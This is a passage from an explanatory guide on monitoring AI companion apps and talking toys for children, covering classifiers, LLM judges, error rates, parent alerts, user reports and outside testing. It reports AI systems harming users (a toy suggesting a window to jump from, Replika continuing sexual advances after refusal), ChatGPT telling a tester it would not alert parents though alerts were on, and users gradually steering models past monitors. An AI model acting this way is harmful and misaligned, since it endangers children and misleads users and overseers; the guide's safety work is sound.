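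Confidentiality rules should not stop reviewers from reporting problems. Google said that VRT's recordings came from a reviewer who had broken its data security policies, and Apple's contractor went to a newspaper partly because the company had not told users that people were listening. A maker can remove two good reasons for leaking a child's conversation by telling users about the review and giving reviewers an independent person to complain to.

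## Setting up automated monitors

Reading conversations at random at the invented product takes 50 days on average to find a harmful one. An automated monitor can score all 200,000 conversations on the day they happen. But it makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a low error rate produces far more false flags than real ones. The amount of harm a monitor helps to find therefore depends on both its accuracy and how many flags people can read.

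### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is software that compares each message with a word list and flags any match. This costs almost nothing and takes less than a thousandth of a second. eSafety reports that Character.AI used a word list to direct users to help when their messages contained terms about suicide or self-harm. A list catches only the exact words on it, so it misses new slang, misspellings and harm in ordinary language. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes test messages that use "unalive" for suicide and "relief lines" for self-harm scars. A maker can add those terms once it knows them, but when a toy suggests jumping from a window, no word in the sentence belongs on a list. A list that includes "kill" will also flag children who say it while pretending to fight dragons.

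A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples scores each text for categories such as violence or self-harm. Many recent classifiers are small language models that developers have trained further for this one job. *Defensive M2S* (2026), a paper on training such models, credits Meta's Llama Guard with pioneering the approach and counts six categories of harm in Llama Guard's original version. A classifier usually scores a text in a fraction of a second and costs little to run. It can catch wording that nobody put on a list, but it tends to miss harms outside its categories.

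A tool's categories also affect how much harmless talk it flags. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three classifiers on the same 258 therapy conversations. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material as unsafe, OpenAI's classifier 2%, and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under its category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which therapists' ordinary suggestions often resembled. A maker should read a tool's category list before looking at its accuracy.

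Classifiers can check inputs, outputs or both. An input check can find a child in distress, and an output check can find dangerous advice. Like a human reviewer, the output check also needs to see the child's question. Some tools judge only one speaker at a time. *LLaVAShield* (2025) had to run Llama Guard 4 twice on each conversation because each run judges only the last speaker.

A more flexible option is to give a general language model the conversation and a written policy, much like the reviewers' rubric, and ask whether the conversation breaks the policy. The maker can cover a new kind of harm by editing the policy, without retraining the model. These models, often called LLM judges, usually take a second or more and cost more than a small classifier. They handle context better but still struggle with subtle manipulation and often mistake fiction for real threats. The team behind Sonder,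 a mental health app, runs its checks as separate LLM judges. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the separation makes the checks harder to bypass and easier to test, and that the team accepts the added delay and cost.

Software can also check a reply while the model is still writing it. The model produces text a few characters at a time, so a streaming check can score the text so far and stop the rest. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a version that does this. A toy could check each sentence before speaking it. A 12-word sentence takes about five seconds to speak, which leaves plenty of time to check the next one, so the child would notice only the delay before the first. However, a reply may become harmful only at the end, after the toy has spoken the beginning. Checking a growing reply repeatedly also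 takes more computation than checking the finished text once. A streaming check is a guardrail because it can stop a reply, but each stop should also raise a flag for a person to read.

Besides stopping a reply, an automated monitor can respond in real time by switching the conversation to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, on a system that does this for sensitive conversations, deciding separately for each message.

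Lastly, software can score a whole conversation after it ends. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the maker can use a large model and run it several times. This is the best way to catch harm that builds up slowly, but it comes too late to prevent harm in that conversation. Anthropic's Clio costs about $98 a day for 200,000 conversations, which gives a rough idea of the price of one pass. A judge that rereads the conversation after each of 20 replies processes about ten times as much text (1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 exchanges instead of 20), so it would cost about $1,000 a day at the same rate. For most toys, it makes sense to run a fast classifier before the toy speaks and an LLM judge on whole conversations every night.

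### Eighteen real flags and 2,000 false ones

Suppose the invented product's monitor has 90% recall, so it flags 18 of the day's 20 harmful conversations, and a false-positive rate of only 1%. The product has 199,980 harmless conversations a day, so the monitor wrongly flags about 2,000 of them. Only 18 of its roughly 2,018 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. Reading all the flagged conversations would take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, and the company has enough staff for about two shifts.

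Even this monitor helps. If reviewers check 200 of its flags a day, picked at random, they will find about 1.8 harmful conversations a day, 90 times as many as they would without it.

Most monitors produce a score, and the maker chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. These invented figures show the usual trade-off:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Hours to read all | Harmful conversations found in 200 readings |
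|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 19.6 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 835 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 | 1.8 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 12 | 200 | 6% | 18 | 11 |
| Very high | 30% | 0.01% | 6 | 20 | 23% | 2 | 6 |

If reviewers can read 200 conversations a day, the company finds the most harm at the high threshold, even though the monitor misses eight of the 20 harmful conversations. At the medium threshold the monitor flags 18 of the 20, but reviewers don't get to about 16 of those because there are so many false flags. Reviewers can get much the same benefit as the high threshold by keeping a lower one and reading the highest scores first. The very high threshold leaves them 174 readings a day for a random sample.

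A maker can use different thresholds for automatic responses and human review. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little damage, so the product can show one even when the monitor's score is low, while people read only the flags with high scores.

Error rates per message and per conversation can also differ widely. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations that contain 20 replies. The hypothetical product would then have about 36,000 wrongly flagged conversations a day.

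### Published error rates

Four tests from 2025 and 2026 cover the kinds of conversation that matter most here:

- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, used 2,921 short exchanges between AI systems and users aged 13 to 21. About a quarter were real and the rest artificial.
- Nelson and colleagues tested tools for detecting users in a mental health crisis. One set contained 1,800 artificial messages, and the other 794 messages from a collection by the chip company NVIDIA.
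- Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, had language models play companion characters while another model played the user and tried to provoke harmful replies.
- Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work.

| Test | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
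|---|---|---|---|
| Young people's chats (Yu and colleagues) | OpenAI moderation | 5% | 0.7% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 1% |
| | YouthSafe | 89% | 21% |
| Crisis messages, artificial (Nelson and colleagues) | OpenAI moderation | 42% | 0.1% |
| | NVIDIA NeMo | 76% | 24% |
| | Verily's filter | 99% | 0.8% |
| Crisis messages, NVIDIA's collection (Nelson and colleagues) | OpenAI moderation | 88% | 10% |
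| | NVIDIA NeMo | 91% | 11% |
| | Verily's filter | 98% | 14% |
| Companion role-play (Liao and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 9% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard with a written policy | 46% | 19% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 with a written policy | 82% | 44% |
| | CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| Mental health app (Stamatis and colleagues) | LLM judge, four runs | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% |

The false-positive rates for young people's chats, and both rates for companion role-play, follow from other scores that the papers report.

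Among general-purpose tools tested on young people's chats, OpenAI's moderation model missed about 95% of the risky exchanges and Llama Guard 3 missed 92%. The test includes many risks that these tools' categories barely cover, such as manipulation and unhealthy social development, so the tools may still do a fair job on the overt content they target. But a maker that relied on one of them would give teenagers almost no protection from manipulation. The evidence for toys is even weaker, because none of the users in the test was under 13.

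YouthSafe, which Yu and colleagues trained on similar exchanges, had 89% recall and 88% precision on a test set in which 63% of the exchanges were risky. At the invented product, the same error rates would give 18 real flags and about 42,000 false ones a day, a precision of 0.04%. The number of false flags could be lower if everyday chat is easier to recognise as harmless, or higher because a conversation contains several exchanges. A buyer should ask for the false-positive rate, because precision on a test set with so much harm in it is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

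The crisis detectors' results changed a lot with the test data. Verily's filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless messages in the set its own staff had built and 14% in the other. OpenAI's tool did better on the other set, where its recall was 88% rather than 42%. Nelson and colleagues also calculated that if 2% of a service's messages came from someone in crisis, precision at the first set's error rates would be about 90% for OpenAI's tool, 72% for Verily's and 6% for NVIDIA's. These tools look for distress in the user's words, so a toy maker would need a different tool to catch bad advice given to a cheerful child.

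### Role-play, manipulation and age

Monitors for companion apps have to distinguish dangerous replies from fiction that involves danger. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) had 20 language models classify 2,123 real conversations with the companion app Replika, which users had posted on Reddit. Some models mistook a shared story about a kidnapping for physical aggression. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 9% of the 465 harmless conversations, GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. A small Qwen model had the lowest false-positive rate, 3%, but its overall accuracy implies that it put only about 41% of the harmful conversations in the right category.

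The harmless conversations in this test were unusually difficult, because at least four of six smaller models had already marked each one as unsafe. The figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but a good one for a maker who wants a second monitor to check the first one's flags. If the second monitor keeps 90% of the invented product's 18 real flags and wrongly keeps 9% of the 2,000 false ones, reviewers would have 16 real flags and 180 false ones, just within the 200 they can read. If it wrongly keeps 26% of the false ones, they would have 536 flags, far more than they can read. The maker should therefore test several second monitors on its own false flags.

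The harmless examples in Liao and colleagues' test were difficult too. Most were conversations cut off one reply before they went wrong, so the high false-positive rates probably overstate the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had supplied the test's labels, checking each conversation for one specific harm. When it had to check for 13 kinds at once, its answers matched those labels only 72% of the time. A maker may get better results from several narrow questions ("Did the character discourage the user from seeing friends?") than from one long policy.

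Manipulation is especially hard to detect. In Ren and colleagues' test, all 20 models had precision below 80% for it, even though the test contained far more harm than normal traffic does. In Liao and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open model for this kind of work, was given a written policy and detected none of the manipulation.

A monitor also works better when it has information about the user. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up relevant risks in a list of 36 before deciding how to respond to a teenager. On 276 three-turn dialogues, the system found the right category of risk 51% of the time from the message alone, and 64% when it also had a profile with details such as age, family and mood. The user's age is probably worth sending to a monitor. A detailed profile would improve detection, but it would also give another system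 sensitive information about a child.

### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, contains rare figures on how often such conversations occur in a very large product:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
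| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (a broader measure that includes suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

About 1,500 of every million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure describes users' states of mind, not harmful replies, so it doesn't measure how common harm is.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these numbers considerably, and that the numbers might change as its methods improved. For example, the psychosis figure is one message in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the detection software wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, and nobody corrected for it, false flags alone would produce the same estimate. The experts who rated ChatGPT's replies in these areas agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so human labels are somewhat uncertain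 too.

More recently, clinicians read 600 random Ash conversations from September and December 2025 and found that six (1%) mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That rate is much higher than OpenAI's figures, as expected for a mental health app, though the two companies counted different things. The higher rate also explains why as many as six of the 11 flags from Ash's LLM judge (55%) were real. With the same error rates, about 1% of flags would be real at the invented product.

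### Faults that a test on typed text can miss

All of these tests used written text, but a toy's monitor reads the speech recogniser's transcript. If a child says "I want to die" and the transcript says "I want to dye", the monitor has nothing to flag. If the recogniser garbles one in five of the phrases that matter, a monitor with 90% recall on correct text would catch about 72% of them. The toy's own replies don't have this problem, since they start as text. The maker can measure the loss by playing recordings of children to the actual toy and comparing the flags with those for a correct transcript. It can also send the monitor the recogniser's second and third most likely transcripts.

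Harm can also build up over many turns that each look harmless. Of the seven-turn role-plays that became unsafe in Liao and colleagues' test, 84% did so only after the character's first reply and 44% only after its third. Mishra and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every message scores below the threshold and only the whole conversation is harmful. They tested monitors on 972 conversations, 750 of which involved a person gradually steering an AI towards something prohibited. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, Qwen3Guard scored the harmful one higher 99.7% of the time. A small version of Llama Guard 3 did so 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both had been nearly perfect on artificial conversations.

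These conversations had only three user turns each. An hour with a toy, at one exchange every 20 seconds, has 180 user turns, and testers have seen safeguards weaken over that time. A maker should score long sessions both whole and in overlapping sections, so that one bad passage isn't missed in an otherwise harmless hour. Some patterns appear only over several days. In 2026 OpenAI described using safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise signs of harmful intent across separate conversations.

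A monitor's average recall can look good even when it works poorly in some languages. Suppose 90% of a product's harmful conversations are in English, where the monitor catches 95%, and the rest are in Polish, where it catches 40%. Overall recall is 89.5%, but Polish-speaking families have poor protection. Nelson and colleagues tested only English messages. They note that language models often transfer well to other languages, but a maker shouldn't assume that its monitor will. It should have native speakers write test conversations in each language it sells in, including the slang that children use, and report recall for each language separately.

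The simplest fault is that the monitor isn't running. A supplier may offer a moderation tool as a separate service, which does nothing until the maker's software sends it text and acts on the result. Some companion apps had no checks on some of their models. To find this fault, an engineer can compare the number of replies the product gave yesterday with the number of checks the tool ran. The engineer can also look for a sudden lack of flags, since a monitor that normally flags 2,000 conversations a day and flags none today has almost certainly broken.

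### Checking that a monitor works

The maker can measure a monitor's recall with seeded test conversations, which are harmful conversations it writes or takes from complaints and outside tests. Staff run them through the real product to check the whole route from the microphone to the reviewer's screen, and use marked test accounts so that they can leave the results out of prevalence figures. SonderMind (2026), the company behind Sonder, has published the sets it uses to calibrate its guardrails, with 200 input and 100 output scenarios. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 seeded conversations, its true recall on conversations of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. Ten examples of each kind of harm would be too few to estimate recall precisely for any one kind.

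Each harmful test conversation needs a harmless one of similar length and topic. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a test collection, every conversation with gradual escalation had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one. A program that only counted turns would have scored perfectly. A toy maker could make the same mistake by taking its harmful examples from hour-long sessions and its harmless ones from short chats.

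The false-positive rate is easier to measure because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If the monitor flags 2,018 of 200,000 conversations, you can tell without reading any of them that the rate can't be much above 1%.

Seeded tests can't reveal a kind of harm nobody thought to include, so people also need to read conversations the monitor didn't flag. The invented product has about 198,000 unflagged conversations a day, two of them harmful, so reviewers reading 200 a day at random would take well over a year on average to find one. They will learn faster from conversations that scored just below the threshold and from those a different monitor flags.

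Slingshot AI used a second monitor to check the safety classifier for its chatbot, Ash. An LLM judge scored 20,000 conversations four times each, and clinicians read the 344 that the judge flagged but the classifier had missed. The judge flagged a conversation if it raised a concern in at least one of the four runs in September, or at least three in December. The clinicians confirmed that 80 of the 344 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Reading 344 conversations at random would probably have turned up one or two of these misses. The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught about 85% of the real cases that the judge flagged. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash had provided crisis resources on its own.

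This method can't find cases that both monitors miss, so the clinicians also read the 600 random conversations. The judge had flagged all six real cases in that sample, but with so few cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%. For the invented product, a random sample of 600 would have a 6% chance of containing even one harmful conversation. Its maker would have to rely mostly on seeded tests and second monitors, and should say so when it reports its recall.

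The maker should repeat these checks after every change to the product's model, the system prompt, the monitor or its policy. A new product model may give the same bad advice in gentler wording, which the monitor may miss. Staff can't test for this with old transcripts, so they need to send the seeded user messages to the new model and score its replies. When the monitor itself changes, the maker can run the old and new versions side by side for a few days and have reviewers read the conversations where the two versions give different results.

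## Using parent alerts and user reports

Families can help with oversight by receiving alerts from the company and sending it reports. When a monitor flags a child's conversation, the company's reviewers may take hours to read it, but the child's parent may be in the next room. Parents can also notice things that monitoring misses, such as a child repeating strange advice at dinner. Both alerts and reports can fail unnoticed. For example, a parent who gets no alerts can't tell whether nothing happened or the system missed something.

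### From a flag to a parent

The best-documented alerts are those in ChatGPT, which has had parental controls since September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small, specially trained team reviews what it finds. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push notification, unless they have opted out. The parents then have to read the message and work out what happened.

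| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags the conversation | It doesn't cover that kind of harm, or it misses this case |
| A person confirms the flag | Nobody is on duty, or the reviewer dismisses a real case |
| The company sends a message | The parent never set up alerts, or has a new phone number |
| The parent reads it | It looks like marketing, or the parent is asleep |
| The transcript explains it | Words are missing, or the parent has no access |

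Losses at each step of the alert process add up. Suppose the invented product's monitor flags 12 of the day's 20 harmful conversations, reviewers confirm 90% of those, 70% of the families have set up alerts, and half of those parents read the message within a day. Only about four of the 20 families would know by the next day (12 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.8).

Sending every flag straight to parents would avoid human review, which is often the slowest step, but most parents would soon stop reading the alerts. Suppose 100,000 families each hold two conversations a day with the product, and the monitor raises 2,000 false flags and 18 real ones a day. The average family would get a false alert every 50 days and a real one every 15 years.

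At a higher threshold, with about 200 false flags and 12 real ones, the company's reviewers could check nearly all of them before alerting parents. But if they work only on weekdays, a flag from Friday evening would wait until Monday. A maker without weekend staff could send the highest-scoring alerts immediately and say in the message that nobody has checked them yet. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms because it considers alerting a parent better than staying silent, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

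### Late alerts and missing words

Two of the toys in Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), Curio's Grem and Bondu, have apps that offer parents transcripts and safety alerts. The testers found that notifications described as "real-time" arrived significantly late, though the published assessment doesn't give the length of the delay. The apps' highlights also didn't reflect the range of topics the testers had discussed.

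Some words were missing from the transcripts without explanation. The speech recogniser may have dropped them, or a filter may have removed them because they were rude. Either way, a parent could misread the conversation. For example, if "window" were missing from a list of places to jump from, the rest of the list might look harmless. An app that removes a word should at least leave a visible gap.

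A tester using a Bondu account with a stated age of 8 made a series of statements about self-harm. The toy responded appropriately, and the system flagged the exchange for the parent. In the next exchange, the toy gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and continued with follow-ups, but the system did not flag it. The parent would therefore have received an alert only about the exchange that the toy handled well.

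This is only one example, but Bondu's monitor plausibly looks mainly for distress in the child's words, as the crisis detectors do.

### Timed tests of ChatGPT's alerts

Two groups have tested ChatGPT's parent alerts by posing as children on accounts linked to a parent's. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026), Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues tried seven kinds of risky conversation and watched the parent's inbox. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers tests from before and after August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a set of protections of the same name. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and discloses that some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates.

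| Test | What the testers sent | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoz and colleagues | Seven kinds of risky conversation | Some for physical harm, pornography and health; none for privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware | 4 and 12 minutes in two examples |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, before the launch | 990 prompts on one account over several weeks | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, after the launch | 450 prompts on one account | 2 | Within an hour |
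| Youth AI Safety Institute, new accounts | More than a dozen conversations of up to an hour | 0 | No alerts |

The testers received two alerts for 450 prompts, which is not a recall of 0.4% because not every prompt called for an alert. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number, and a parent would not want an email for each one. A fairer measure would be the share of separate crises that led to an alert, but the published counts don't include it. A parent would still want a second alert if the danger continued, and the testers never got one.

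More worryingly, none of the conversations on the new accounts led to an alert, even though the testers played four teenagers who explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. Each conversation lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is.

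OpenAI explains the missing alerts differently, saying that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours because it first checks the parent's identity, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, so the delay may be why they produced no alerts, but others had been linked for longer and also produced none. The assessment doesn't include the number of accounts in each group.

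Chance could also explain part of the result. The two older accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, or about one in 200. If the new accounts sent 300 such prompts between them, the same rate would produce one or two alerts on average, and none about 22% of the time. Alerts may therefore be rare on old and new accounts alike, which would still be a problem for parents who rely on them.

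OpenAI has promised faster alerts since the launch. In 2025 it expected alerts to arrive hours after a flag, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. Movieguide reported second-hand that some came up to 24 hours late or not at all. OpenAI now says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. The two alerts after the August launch met that target.

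Some smaller services alert parents in well under an hour. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's evaluations of AI mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

Parents also need to know which alerts are active. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026 but didn't start them until 10 September. During those 23 days, a parent who had read the announcement could have taken not getting an alert as a good sign.

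No comparable timed tests of Meta AI, Character.AI or the main voice assistants appear to be public. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), but their introduction doesn't show how quickly a parent would learn of a dangerous conversation.

ChatGPT's alerts have the same limitation as Bondu's, because they are mostly about what the child says. In one of Ersoz and colleagues' examples, someone using an account for a child aged 10 to 12 asked how to find out where a person lived. ChatGPT gave partial guidance on public records, and the parent got no alert. A company could have an excellent system for detecting distressed teenagers and still learn very little from it about its product's bad answers.

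### What parents can and can't notice

In Common Sense Media's poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. That figure is a share of families, so it can't be compared with the 27% of replies that testers judged inappropriate.

The poll can't show whether inappropriate remarks are rare, or common but missed or forgotten by nearly all parents. If one conversation in 10,000 included such a remark, and each family held two conversations a day for six months, about 3.6% of families would hear one. Parents could then report a figure close to 4% even if they noticed almost every remark. If 27% of everyday replies were inappropriate, a child would have a 96% chance of hearing at least one in the first ten replies, and a figure of 4% would mean that nearly all parents had missed or forgotten them.

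The 4% is also probably no more than about 20 people. Nearly half of the 1,004 parents polled had bought or considered buying an AI toy, so fewer than half probably had a child who used one.

To find out how much parents miss, a maker would need to compare parents' reports with reviewers' findings for the same conversations. It could ask a few hundred volunteer families each week whether the toy had said anything inappropriate, then have reviewers read those families' transcripts without seeing the parents' answers. For now, the poll's most useful figure is probably the 33% of parents who were unsure, because with that many unsure, a maker can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its toy is safe.

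### What a low number of reports means

eSafety also asked the four companion apps how many user reports they had received worldwide from July to September 2025 and confirmed as breaches of their terms of service.

| App | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | Not covered by its terms | 47 | Not covered by its terms |
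| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Nomi had no dedicated safety staff and left some of its models unchecked, yet its low report counts make it look by far the safest app in this table. The counts are low partly because Nomi has fewer users. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, 5% had used Character.AI and 0.3% had used Nomi. If Nomi had received as many reports relative to its share of users as Character.AI did, it would have had about 92 about child sexual exploitation and 39 about self-harm. This comparison is very rough, since 0.3% of the survey is about six children and the reports came from users of all ages around the world. Still, having fewer users probably doesn't fully explain Nomi's counts of two.

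The count can also be low because users can't find the report button, don't expect anyone to answer, or wanted the content they received. A report is also counted only if the company confirms that the content broke its rules. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography, so it had no rule for pornographic content to break. Someone also has to read a report before the company can confirm it, and that is less likely at a company with no moderators.

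Chub AI's 47 confirmed reports over three months all concerned drawings. They all came from trusted flaggers, who are outside people or groups with expertise in harmful content, and none came from ordinary users.

Chai's figures show that a poor reporting channel doesn't always explain low report counts. Scaled by the same survey, Chai's 504 pornography reports are close to what Character.AI's figures would predict, so its users were clearly able to report content. But Chai confirmed only eight reports of child sexual exploitation, when the same calculation would predict about 300. Perhaps the app produced less of this material, users who saw it didn't want to report it, or moderators recorded it as pornography.

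Chai later upgraded its reporting system. If the upgrade worked, reports should have gone up, so a manager who earns a bonus for keeping complaints low would have a reason to oppose it. A company can learn more from the number of reports per million conversations, the share of reports that someone opened, and how long it took to open them than from the total number of reports. It can also test the system by asking ten employees from other departments to report a problem from home and tracking what happens to their reports.

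Reports are worth this effort even if very few people make them. The invented product has 20 harmful conversations a day. If parents reported only one in 100 of them, the company would hear about one every five days, while its reviewers, reading at random, would find one every 50 days.

### Complaints in app-store reviews

Users who can't find a report button, or don't trust it, may complain in public. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of the companion app Replika from the US Google Play store, from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and long reviews, they used software to select the 35,105 negative ones. They then used a language model to find 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment by the chatbot, and people confirmed 800 of them.

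In 177 of the 800 reviews, users said the chatbot persisted with inappropriate behaviour. In 106 they described unwanted photo exchanges, and in 85 failed safety measures, such as a chatbot that ignored a command to stop. Some complaints concerned minors. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) likewise reports that some Replika users, including underage ones, received unwanted sexual advances even after saying no.

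The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of the total, but this isn't the share of users who had the problem, because most users never write a review. The initial filter would also have excluded a five-star review with a complaint in the middle, and nobody checked for missed cases among the reviews that the language model passed over.

The 35,105 negative reviews averaged about 16 a day over six years, so the maker, Luka, could have read them in about a quarter of an hour a day, at a minute each. The study doesn't establish whether anyone at Luka did, and a company can read complaints without acting on them. But a maker that wants to know what its product says to people at home can start with its reviews, without logging or monitoring conversations. It should read reviews in every language it sells in, and include retailers' sites and online forums.

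### A report button and an alert that people can use

A companion app's report button is best placed beside each reply, and users should be able to press it without deciding which rule the reply broke. Small children with talking toys can't use such a button, and their parents often hear about a remark days later, so the toy's app should let parents find a conversation by date and report it even if they aren't sure exactly what the toy said. Grandparents and teachers also hear toys talk, so there should be a web form that doesn't require an account.

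With the reporter's permission, a user report should automatically include the conversation and the model and prompt versions. It also needs to reach someone who can investigate. In the earlier example, a father's message to customer support about the toy suggesting a window took four days to reach such a person. A form that sends any report that mentions injury, sex or self-harm directly to safety staff could prevent most of that delay.

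People are more likely to report again if they get an acknowledgement and later hear what the company found. Common Sense Media notes that parents can complain about AI toys but have no systematic way to make sure the products improve.

Users may also worry about being punished. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that when users reported certain harmful images, the companies removed the images and banned the relevant account. Someone attached to a companion may not report its behaviour if they think they could lose it. The company should promise that users won't lose their account for honestly reporting a reply.

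Alerts need to give parents enough information to act. ChatGPT's alerts named the child and the general topic but not the time of the conversation. According to Consumer Reports, linking a parent's account to a child's doesn't let the parent see the chat history unless something the child says triggers a safety notification. A more useful message from a toy might read: "At 7:42 this evening, the toy suggested jumping from a window. Nobody at our company has checked this yet. Please talk to your child now. You can read the conversation here."

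The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends that OpenAI publish what triggers an alert and how long alerts should take. Ersoz and colleagues suggest letting parents choose extra categories and sending them a short summary when the child sees a safety warning on screen. A maker could also send a test alert during setup to catch wrong phone numbers and full inboxes.

Whenever an AI toy alerts a parent to a bad reply, the toy's maker needs a copy of the alert too. The parent can take the toy away, but only the maker can fix the fault or warn other families.

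### When the parent is the danger

The main objection to alerts is that they can reveal teenagers' private concerns to their parents. A teenager may be asking ChatGPT about an abusive parent, a pregnancy or their sexuality. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests included a fictional teenager with an abusive father, and a message warning that a father would become violent if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert could put such a teenager in more danger, and even teenagers with kind parents may stop asking for help if they expect their parents to get an alert.

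This objection is weak for a toy that talks to a four-year-old but much stronger for a companion app used by 16-year-olds. For the app, it justifies telling parents less, but not dropping alerts altogether, since a parent may be the only person close enough to stop a suicide attempt. Most alerts about teenagers need only include the time, the general subject and advice on what to do, without the teenager's own words.

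Before anyone contacts the parent, a trained reviewer should also check whether the conversation describes danger at home. If it does, the company needs to contact someone else, such as a child protection service or a second adult whom the teenager chose when setting up the account. The company can't safely automate this decision fully, so it has good reason to pay for reviewers at night and at weekends.

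Teenagers should know about the alerts before they confide in the product. ChatGPT told one tester on a linked account that it wouldn't contact parents, although notifications were on. Some teenagers who know about the alerts will avoid them, and ChatGPT lets them unlink their account at any time. But a teenager who learns about the alerts only when a parent brings one up is unlikely to trust the product with the next crisis, and may not trust the parent either.

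Alerts about the product's own mistakes raise fewer of these problems. If a companion app encourages a 16-year-old to stop eating, the company can correct the advice and show the teenager where to get help. It can fix the fault without telling the parents, though it may still need to warn them if the teenager is in danger.

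## Testing a product from outside

Anyone can test a talking toy by buying one and talking to it. Testers don't need the maker's permission or its logs, which is partly why consumer groups and journalists have found so many of the known failures. They can prove that a toy gives dangerous answers, but because they hear only what it says to them, they can't tell how many children have heard one.

### A test that other people can repeat

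1. Buy the toy from an ordinary shop without telling the maker. A sample that the maker supplies could have stricter settings than the toys families get.
2. Set it up as a parent would, with a child's age if the app asks for one. Then run the whole test again with a second age.
3. Write the questions before the first session. They should cover dangerous objects, sex, drugs, self-harm, keeping secrets and running away, in words a child might use. Add some harmless questions, because a toy that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
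4. Leave time for free play, in which testers talk about whatever comes up.
5. Let some sessions run for an hour.
6. Repeat every scripted question in many separate sessions.
7. Film everything, including the toy's screen and the parents' app.
8. Write down the date, the software versions and any model the toy lets you choose. Check them again on the last day, in case the maker updated the toy during the test.
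9. Have two people rate the replies separately against a written rubric, and publish how often they disagreed.

Repeated sessions provide much less evidence if the toy remembers earlier ones, since ten sessions on one account may then amount to one long session. The tester should delete the toy's history or open a new account before each session.

Failures in long sessions are hard to interpret because testers tend to ask bolder questions as time passes. A toy that fails after 45 minutes may have failed because of the question rather than the length of the session. To find out which, a tester can ask the same question at the start of 20 sessions and 45 minutes into 20 others that have been harmless so far. If the toy fails once in the first group and eight times in the second, the length almost certainly matters, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

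It also helps to record who raised the subject. A toy that explains bondage when an adult asks about it has too weak a filter, but it is much more worrying if the toy brings up bondage itself, because a child could hear about it without asking.

### Why ten sessions are too few

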